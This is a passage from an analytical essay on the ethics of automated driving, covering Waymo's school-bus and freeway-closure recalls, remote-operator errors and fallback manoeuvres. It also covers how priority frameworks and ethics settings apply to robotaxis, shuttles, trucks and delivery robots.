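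NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later incident in which a human made the mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote operator in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo.

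The car's first response was right, and asking for help made the outcome worse. A designer could guard against this by requiring a second opinion whenever an answer would let the car do something dangerous. If each operator wrongly said "No" once in 100 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times. A second opinion would make the car wait longer, which is easy to accept behind a school bus, but it would also have doubled the number of questions during the power cut.

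NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), what criteria let the car or a remote operator decide to pass a stopped school bus. On 9 November 2026, it opened a further inquiry into whether the software update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The incidents may have different causes that look the same on video. A car that gives too much weight to courtesy and a car that has received a wrong answer from a remote operator both stop for a bus and then drive past it.

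### Closed freeway lanes

Freeway roadworks caused a similar series of failures that continued after an update. The first three rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo filing, and the last two come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | In six events, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
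| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Whole driverless fleet | Waymo updated the software |
| 5 November | Route 101, near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | A car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic |

Waymo attributed the May events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or to failing to recognise the construction zone. A car that doesn't recognise roadworks needs better perception, whereas one that recognises them and enters anyway to avoid another hazard has the wrong priorities. Waymo did not state in the filing how many of the seven cars had each problem.

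The June update addressed both, by improving recognition and giving construction zones a higher priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one, which helps even if the car remains unsure. But slowing down on a fast road has its own danger. Another filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. One possible explanation is that the software gave too much weight to the risk of a crash from behind.

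Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a freeway construction zone. An operator can help such a car leave the zone, but usually cannot decide in time whether it should enter it. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 290 metres while waiting ten seconds for an answer.

The incident on 6 November involved a traffic break, in which police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Drivers may often pass a slow vehicle when there is a gap, but not when a police officer is using it to block the road. It is not clear from the footage whether the car failed to recognise the manoeuvre or gave it too little weight.

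California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department told ABC News (*Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026) that it acted because of "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment, despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the recent incidents were largely isolated and had caused no injuries or collisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, since an event can be rare per mile and still recur after each attempted fix, but the recurrence matters more to road workers.

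Waymo paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. On 20 November it announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and the second concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One of the two recalls still had no fix at the end of the month.

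### Passengers who do not wake up

Some unfamiliar situations arise inside the car. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep while riding home late at night from a birthday party in Los Angeles. He woke to firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

A passenger who doesn't respond may be asleep or may have had a stroke or an overdose. Calling an ambulance may save the passenger's life, but it disturbs most passengers needlessly and occupies a crew that someone else may need. Suppose one unresponsive passenger in 500 is seriously ill, and a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a needless call. If a needless call counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 2 for not calling and about 1 for calling, so the company should call. If only one in 2,000 were ill, the expected harm of not calling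 would fall to 0.5, and the company should not call.

A taxi driver could resolve most of this uncertainty by speaking loudly or shaking the passenger's shoulder. A robotaxi company can try sounds, lights and a voice call first, which may be better than working out exactly when to call an ambulance. It could also ask passengers in advance how they would like to be woken. Millar's argument from medical consent fits this case well, because most of the risk falls on the person who chooses. But passengers still cannot decide everything for themselves, since every needless call takes an ambulance crew away from other people.

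### What a low crash rate measures

Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these cases might suggest. Potter reports the company's own figures, which show that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones in their driverless miles than human-driven vehicles. This is strong evidence that the cars prevent injuries, and anyone who wants to take them off the road because of these failures has to weigh those injuries too.

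The crash figures contain much less information about value conflicts, because a badly resolved conflict usually doesn't end in a crash. Neither the school-bus fault nor the two freeway incidents in November caused a collision, so these trips count as safe in a crash analysis. Such an analysis also leaves out a patient whose ambulance arrives late because a robotaxi is waiting for an answer. A company could even improve its crash rate by making its cars more hesitant, which would delay everyone behind them.

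Miles are also a poor unit for counting such failures. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, which is roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. Almost none of those miles involved a stopped school bus, so this rate doesn't show how often the cars failed when they met one. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had done so. If the fleet had met 1,000 stopped buses in that time, 12 citations would mean an error in at least 1.2% of encounters; if it had met 100,000, the minimum would be 0.012%.

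### What developers publish about their choices

Companies write about ethics but seldom about specific trade-offs. In *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) systematically reviewed industry reports and academic literature. Companies and academics both prioritized safety and cybersecurity and accepted that autonomous vehicles will not eliminate crashes. Academics concentrated on trolley problems. Companies did not discuss such dilemmas directly, but they alluded to extreme situations in which a crash is unavoidable and were perhaps too optimistic about what technology could do in them.

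Companies also differed in how much authority they gave remote operators, and after the wrong answer in Austin this difference matters more than it may have seemed to in 2022. They appeared to design for the lowest liability, relying on rules and regulations, quick investigations and collision-avoidance software. Liability and ethics often favor the same action, such as avoiding a collision with a person. They can conflict when waiting is legally safe for the company but harmful to others, as it was when cars stood at dark junctions.

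Waymo's recall reports describe two cases in which its software ranked priorities in the wrong order. In one, it put avoiding delay to a school bus ahead of staying stopped for it, and in the other, it put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of keeping out of roadworks. A company files such a report only after it has identified a defect, so the public does not learn about rankings that work or those whose harm nobody has noticed. The explanation in the report is also the company's own. NHTSA can demand more, and in the school-bus investigation it asked for video, the car's planned paths, its predictions of other people's movements and a brief explanation of each decision. An investigator could use these materials to test the company's account instead of inferring a reason from the car's behaviour.

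Most of a driverless vehicle's everyday choices never appear in defect filings. For example, if a Waymo vehicle stays behind a slow cyclist for ten minutes and nobody complains, the company has no defect to report.

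## Comparing private cars, robotaxis, shuttles, trucks and delivery robots

The best records of driverless vehicles come from robotaxis, and most of the surveys and simulations are about cars. Shuttles, trucks and pavement delivery robots use similar software, so a developer may want to give them the same values. But a framework that works for one service and setting can fail in another because it assumes something that is missing there, such as a driver or a seat belt.

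The table describes typical cases. The masses and speeds are rough figures, and individual models vary.

| Use | Who is aboard | Who can take over | Mass and speed | Operating area | Who sets priorities | Fallback manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | Owner, family or friends | The driver at Level 3, possibly nobody at Level 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 tonnes, up to motorway speed | Wherever the owner goes within the domain | Manufacturer, perhaps with owner settings | Hand over, pull over, stop in lane |
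| Robotaxi | Paying passengers or nobody | Remote operator advises, staff can drive out to it | 2 to 2.5 tonnes, up to motorway speed | Approved parts of cities, some motorways | Fleet operator | Pull over, stop in lane, wait for advice |
| Shuttle | Up to about 15 riders, some standing | An attendant if there is one, otherwise remote staff | About 3 tonnes loaded, often below 25 km/h | Short fixed route | Operator and the city or campus that hires it | Brake gently, wait at the next stop |
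| Truck | Often nobody | Remote operator advises, roadside crew can come | Up to about 36 tonnes in the US, motorway speed | Mostly motorways between depots | Developer and haulage company | Reach an exit or hard shoulder, stop in lane as a last resort |
| Delivery robot | Nobody | Remote operator, or a passer-by who lifts it | 20 to 50 kg, walking pace | Pavements and crossings | Delivery company | Stop, or move to the edge of the pavement |

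A delivery robot needs an ethical framework even though a 36-tonne truck at 90 km/h has about 160,000 times the kinetic energy of a 50 kg robot at 6 km/h. The main danger on a pavement is that a frail person falls over, and a planner built for cars would miss most of the harm that such a robot can do. Geisslinger's planner, for example, uses a harm formula derived from road crashes. If the robot bumped into a standing 70 kg pedestrian, it would change that person's speed by only 0.7 metres per second, which implies almost no injury under the formula.

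### Handing over when nobody is there

Rakow and colleagues distinguish between delegating a conflict, which makes someone else responsible for resolving it, and transferring control, which makes someone else drive. In a Level 3 car, the driver takes on both tasks. In a truck with no one on board, a remote operator may decide that the truck should leave the motorway, but the software still steers. A framework that treats delegation and transfer as one step does not specify who is responsible if the operator's decision is sound but the truck carries it out badly.

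Suppose a vehicle must ask its driver what to do when values conflict, and stop if it gets no answer within ten seconds. A private car would rarely have to stop, because its driver would answer unless asleep. A truck with nobody on board would stop every time, even though nobody chose that policy. If such a conflict comes up once every 1,000 miles, a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year would stop 100 times a year.

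Older rules for human drivers have the same gap. American trucking rules have long required the driver of a truck stopped on the road to set out warning triangles. Software can choose a good place to stop, but a driverless truck has no one aboard to set out the triangles.

A vehicle can refer an uncertain decision to a remote operator, but operators are not interchangeable. US Senator Markey investigated remote assistance and found that companies differ in where their operators work, what qualifications they need and what standards apply to connection delays (Markey, 2026). He asked NHTSA to open its own investigation and argued for tighter regulation, so his letter is not a neutral audit, but the variation matters for any framework that relies on asking a human. The type of vehicle matters too, because a delay that is acceptable for a delivery robot may be far too long for a truck. In half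 a second, the robot moves less than a metre, while a truck at 65 miles per hour moves about 14.5 metres.

### When stopping causes the harm

*Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) distinguishes safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. At a junction, safety means no collisions and liveness means that every vehicle eventually gets across. A vehicle that stops and stays put may satisfy safety but violate liveness for everyone behind it.

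The danger of stopping in a lane depends on where the vehicle operates. A car whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 17 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and about 113 metres from 110 km/h. A truck that stops just beyond a motorway bend may be hidden from approaching drivers until they are too close to stop, while a shuttle that does the same on a campus road is mostly a nuisance. To estimate the risk, a haulage company would also need to know how often its trucks stop in live lanes and how long they stay there.

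A delivery robot can usually stop without causing harm, but where it stops can matter more than how fast it moves. Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, reported in 2019 that a delivery robot waiting on a kerb ramp had kept her from getting out of the road. Someone on foot could have stepped onto the kerb beside the robot, so the ramp would have been a sensible place to wait if everyone could climb a kerb.

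### Emergency vehicles

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about driverless vehicles that interfere with emergency crews. NHTSA had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison called these failures a "functional insufficiency" and wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

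Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo, which then had driverless operations in 11 US cities, as the unmistakable target of NHTSA's letter. However, NHTSA did not identify specific incidents or name the companies that received the letter (Carrier Management, 2026). As with Waymo's incursions into closed freeway lanes, it is therefore hard to tell how many of the failures at emergency scenes came from poor recognition and how many from the wrong priorities.

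A planner that measures risk only by collisions, as a crash analysis does, leaves out harm to a patient waiting for an ambulance that the car is blocking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ambulance in 50 is on its way to a patient whose chance of dying rises by 5 percentage points with each minute of delay. Blocking an ambulance for a minute then causes 0.001 expected deaths. If moving out of its way has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing someone, staying put causes 100 times as many expected deaths. The planner would still keep the car where it is, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone.

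A rule such as "stop when you see flashing lights" also has different effects in different vehicles. A person in a private car may be able to move it when a firefighter shouts. Two firefighters can lift a delivery robot out of the way, but not a loaded truck. A shuttle may have riders who need help getting off before anyone can tow it. Emergency crews therefore need a different way to move each type of vehicle, even if all of them follow the principle that ambulances go first.

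Texas will require companies that run autonomous fleets to have licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A San Francisco supervisor has proposed fines for vehicles that interfere with emergency operations (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). California will fine companies whose vehicles block crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). That threshold gives companies a reason to retrieve stranded cars quickly, but much less reason to prevent a three-minute blockage, which could be long enough for someone to die.

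### Whose preferences the weights leave out

A planner's weights may come from people who will never be in the position of those it affects. *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues, reports a 2021 survey of 516 Australian adults about six crash dilemmas involving personal vehicles. About a fifth said they owned a Level 2 car, which a driver must still supervise. When the car had to kill either its passenger or an innocent bystander, 26% of these owners wanted it to kill the bystander, compared with 12% of the other respondents.

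Owners may have answered differently because they imagined themselves as passengers, or because people who buy such cars are more self-protective. One in five seems a high rate of ownership for 2021, so some respondents may have misunderstood the question. Still, if answers vary this much between people who own different cars, car owners' answers may not apply to people who ride shuttles or share a pavement with robots.

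Such weights can leave out the risk to standing riders. A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h needs about 2.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which a belted passenger can tolerate but which would throw a standing one to the floor. At a gentler 2 metres per second squared, it needs 7.7 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the shuttle must either brake hard enough to injure its standing riders or hit the pedestrian. A planner that counts only collisions would treat hard braking as harmless, which is nearly true in a car where everyone is belted in but not in a shuttle with standing riders.

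A shuttle operator could make this conflict rarer by driving more slowly, adding seats or leaving more room near crossings. Similarly, designers could address Ackerman's case by programming the robot never to wait on kerb ramps. Neither remedy is technically difficult, but designers would first need to know about these problems, and a survey of motorists is unlikely to reveal them.

### Letting the passenger choose

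Millar's argument that passengers should make some life-and-death decisions for themselves has led to a more concrete proposal. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial with an altruistic, an impartial and an egoistic setting. They also describe a continuous version, which gives the passenger's life a weight w and the life of a person outside a weight 1 − w. The car then compares two numbers:

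- swerving: w × the probability that the passenger dies
- going straight: (1 − w) × the probability that the person outside dies

In an example from Contissa and colleagues, w is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the other person. The weighted risks are 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the second probability were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. With w at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. They also expect selfish settings to cost more to insure.

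Their case for the dial is largely legal. The law may excuse drivers who harm someone else because they had no other way to save their own lives. A programmer is in no danger and may not be able to use this defence, but a passenger who set the dial might. But Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, warns that a setting that clears the company of blame may leave users solely responsible.

The legal argument fits private cars much better than the other vehicles. Contissa and colleagues hold that when no passenger's life is at stake, the setting is irrelevant and the car should minimise deaths. An empty truck or a delivery robot has no passenger, so a dial would have no effect. On a shuttle, riders might want different settings. A robotaxi passenger could choose a setting for each ride, but the company would then have to insure trips whose settings favour the passenger to different degrees.

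### Mandatory settings, random choice and no settings

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that letting owners choose their cars' ethics settings would make everyone less safe. For example, each person's yearly risk of dying on the road might be 2 in a million if all cars minimise total harm and 3 in a million if all cars are selfish. Someone who alone switches to a selfish car would have a risk of 1.5 in a million, and someone who alone keeps a harm-minimising car would have a risk of 3.5 in a million. Each owner lowers their own risk by switching, whatever the others do, but if everyone switches, everyone's risk rises from 2 to 3 in a million. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to require one setting that minimises harm for everyone affected.

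This argument assumes that most people would choose selfishly, and the evidence for that is mixed. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64% said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. In the Australian dilemma with the bystander, by contrast, only about 15% of respondents wanted the car to kill the bystander, while 30% wanted it to sacrifice the passenger. The remaining 55% wanted the car to choose at random.

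Rafiee and colleagues offered this random option in all six dilemmas, and it was the most popular answer in five. In one of those five it led narrowly, with about 47% against 44% for braking, which would save a pedestrian but harm a motorcyclist. In the sixth dilemma, most of those who rejected the random option preferred to seriously injure a helmeted motorcyclist rather than let anyone die. Rafiee and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should take lotteries seriously because they are simple and do not favour any group.

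Choosing between outcomes by lottery is fair to individuals but doesn't account for how many people each outcome would kill. If one outcome kills a pedestrian and the other kills three passengers, an even lottery causes two deaths on average, twice as many as necessary. The odds also depend on how the software lists the outcomes. If a planner generates three trajectories that hit a cyclist and one that hits a wall, and gives each an equal chance, the cyclist is hit three times out of four. A truck and a shuttle in the same scene can make different manoeuvres, so the same lottery could give the cyclist different odds.

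The same rule to minimise harm would also lead to different decisions in different types of vehicle. A vehicle might have to choose between killing a pedestrian and swerving, which gives each person aboard a 10% chance of dying. With one passenger, swerving causes 0.1 expected deaths, so the vehicle swerves. With 12 shuttle riders, it causes 1.2, so the vehicle hits the pedestrian. Some people would accept that result, but it makes a pedestrian's protection depend on how many people are in the approaching vehicle.

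Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that selfish owners would use other people merely as means to their own survival, and that a state that sacrifices some people to save more would also treat people merely as means, while overriding individuals' moral judgment. He adds that even someone concerned only with consequences should worry that such a system could spread fear, just as people would be afraid if hospitals could kill one healthy visitor to save several patients. He would rather build vehicles with no rules for choosing one life over another.

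A vehicle without the rule would still need a default, such as braking in its lane. The consequences are fairly mild for a shuttle at 20 km/h. A truck at 90 km/h takes far longer to stop, so the same default puts much more of the danger on the people in front of it. Leaving out the rule therefore has different moral consequences for different vehicles.

A compromise may suit private cars best. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for mandatory default settings that users can change within limits. This respects owners with strong views and prevents the most selfish choices. But many people never change a default, so whoever sets the defaults will still make most of the decisions.

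### When the operator chooses

The company that runs a robotaxi or truck fleet usually decides how its vehicles handle risk, and it may have good reason to choose differently from an individual. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf an automated system acts. A system that acts for an individual user may need to share that person's caution. If it acts for a designer or regulator who controls many systems, it should judge its choices by their combined results.

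In one of Thoma's examples, a car in a dangerous situation can either stay in its lane or change lanes. Staying seems safer to a cautious person, but changing lanes leads to fewer deaths on average. Across 100,000 such choices, staying would cause about 300 deaths and changing lanes about 200, with only a 0.7% chance of more than 250. An individual who faces the choice once may reasonably prefer to stay, but a company that makes it 100,000 times can be almost certain that always staying would lead to more deaths.

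Thoma argues that the two points of view cannot be combined by sharing responsibility, because designers must decide how to frame the choice before they write the software. The wider view seems clearly right for an empty truck, since there is no user aboard whose attitude to risk designers could respect. A private car is the hardest case, because its owner has some claim to a cautious car, while its manufacturer knows the effect of the same caution across every car it sells.

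Thoma's calculation depends on the 100,000 outcomes being independent, so that good and bad luck even out. But vehicles with the same software share its mistakes. If their sensors all underestimate the speed of motorcycles in the next lane, changing lanes could be the deadlier option every time, and repeating it would add deaths. A fleet operator should therefore be less confident in such averages than the calculation alone would justify, at least until it has tested the estimates behind them.

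### One policy copied across a fleet

Copying the same software across a fleet also changes who suffers from a mistake. Suppose human drivers fail to notice wheelchair users at crossings 2% of the time, roughly at random. Each wheelchair user then has a dangerous encounter about once in 50 crossings. Now suppose a fleet always recognises 98% of wheelchair users but never the other 2%, perhaps because their chairs have an unusual shape. The average error rate is the same, but those few people are in danger every time they meet one of the fleet's vehicles.

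A small bias in values can become systematic in the same way. A driver who passes cyclists too closely is a hazard to the cyclists he or she meets, but other drivers may leave more room. If a fleet gives slightly too little weight to cyclists' comfort, every one of its cars passes too closely, though perhaps never closely enough to prompt a complaint. Cyclists in a city where that fleet dominates cannot avoid these cars.

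Fleet operators can also correct their vehicles' mistakes faster than human drivers can correct their own, as Waymo did when it updated more than 3,000 cars after the school-bus incidents. But operators have to find a bias before they can correct it, and average results could hide both the unrecognised wheelchairs and the close passes.

Mariani and colleagues note that private cars compete for parking spaces and passengers, whereas a fleet benefits when its vehicles share them out. This cooperation can leave outsiders worse off. Trucks may drive in close convoys to save fuel, for example, but the small gaps between them may make it harder for other drivers to reach an exit.

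### Three ways to adapt a framework

One remedy is to set the same core requirements for every type of vehicle but vary how each type meets them. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) teaches a similar method for AI systems in general. It starts from shared requirements, such as safety and human oversight, and then selects practical measures for each setting, since a measure that suits one may be ineffective or disproportionate in another. For vehicles, a requirement to protect people aboard might lead to limits on hard braking in a shuttle but not in a car where everyone wears a seat belt. Regulators would need to learn only one framework, and lessons from robotaxis could quickly be applied to trucks.

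The weakness of a common core is that adjusting its numbers doesn't help when a vehicle lacks something the core depends on. An engineer can extend the wait for a driver's answer from ten seconds to thirty, but a truck with nobody aboard has no driver to answer. To cover such vehicles, the core would have to require only that somebody suitable makes the decision in time. That requirement is easy to accept, but it leaves most of the difficult work to whoever applies it.

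Separate frameworks avoid this by starting from the people each vehicle affects. A delivery company would consult wheelchair users before deciding where robots may wait, and a shuttle operator would ask standing riders how hard the shuttle may brake. The drawback is that these vehicles share the same streets. A cyclist may not know whether the van behind is carrying passengers or parcels, and should not have to guess how much room it will leave. Some vehicles also change use during the day. A robotaxi may drive empty or carry a parcel between rides, so it would need to switch frameworks without changing how it treats the people around it.

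The last remedy is to set shared limits and let local authorities or operators decide the rest, much as value-aligned operational design domains let priorities vary with the setting. The German and European bans on choosing victims by personal characteristics are limits of this kind, and a duty to clear the way for ambulances could be another. This remedy seems the most promising of the three, because people who disagree about punctuality can still agree that an ambulance goes first. But limits can also conflict. For example, someone has to decide beforehand whether a car may drive onto a pavement when that is the only way to let an ambulance through.

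Some vehicles are much easier to govern locally than others. A delivery robot may spend its whole working life in one neighbourhood, so its operator can learn the local rules and consult residents. A truck might cross several states in a day, and software that changed its priorities at each border would be hard to test and hard for other drivers to predict. It would make sense to set most of a truck's priorities nationally and let cities set more of a delivery robot's.

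The choice among these remedies rests mostly on argument rather than data. Rafiee and colleagues asked only about personal vehicles, and the simulations by Geisslinger's and Tolksdorf's groups compared ways of sharing risk rather than types of vehicle. NHTSA's letter contains no rates for comparing fleets. Researchers could start comparing vehicle types by running the same planner with the same weights in a simulated car, a shuttle with standing riders and a loaded truck, then counting falls and blocked ambulances as well as collisions.
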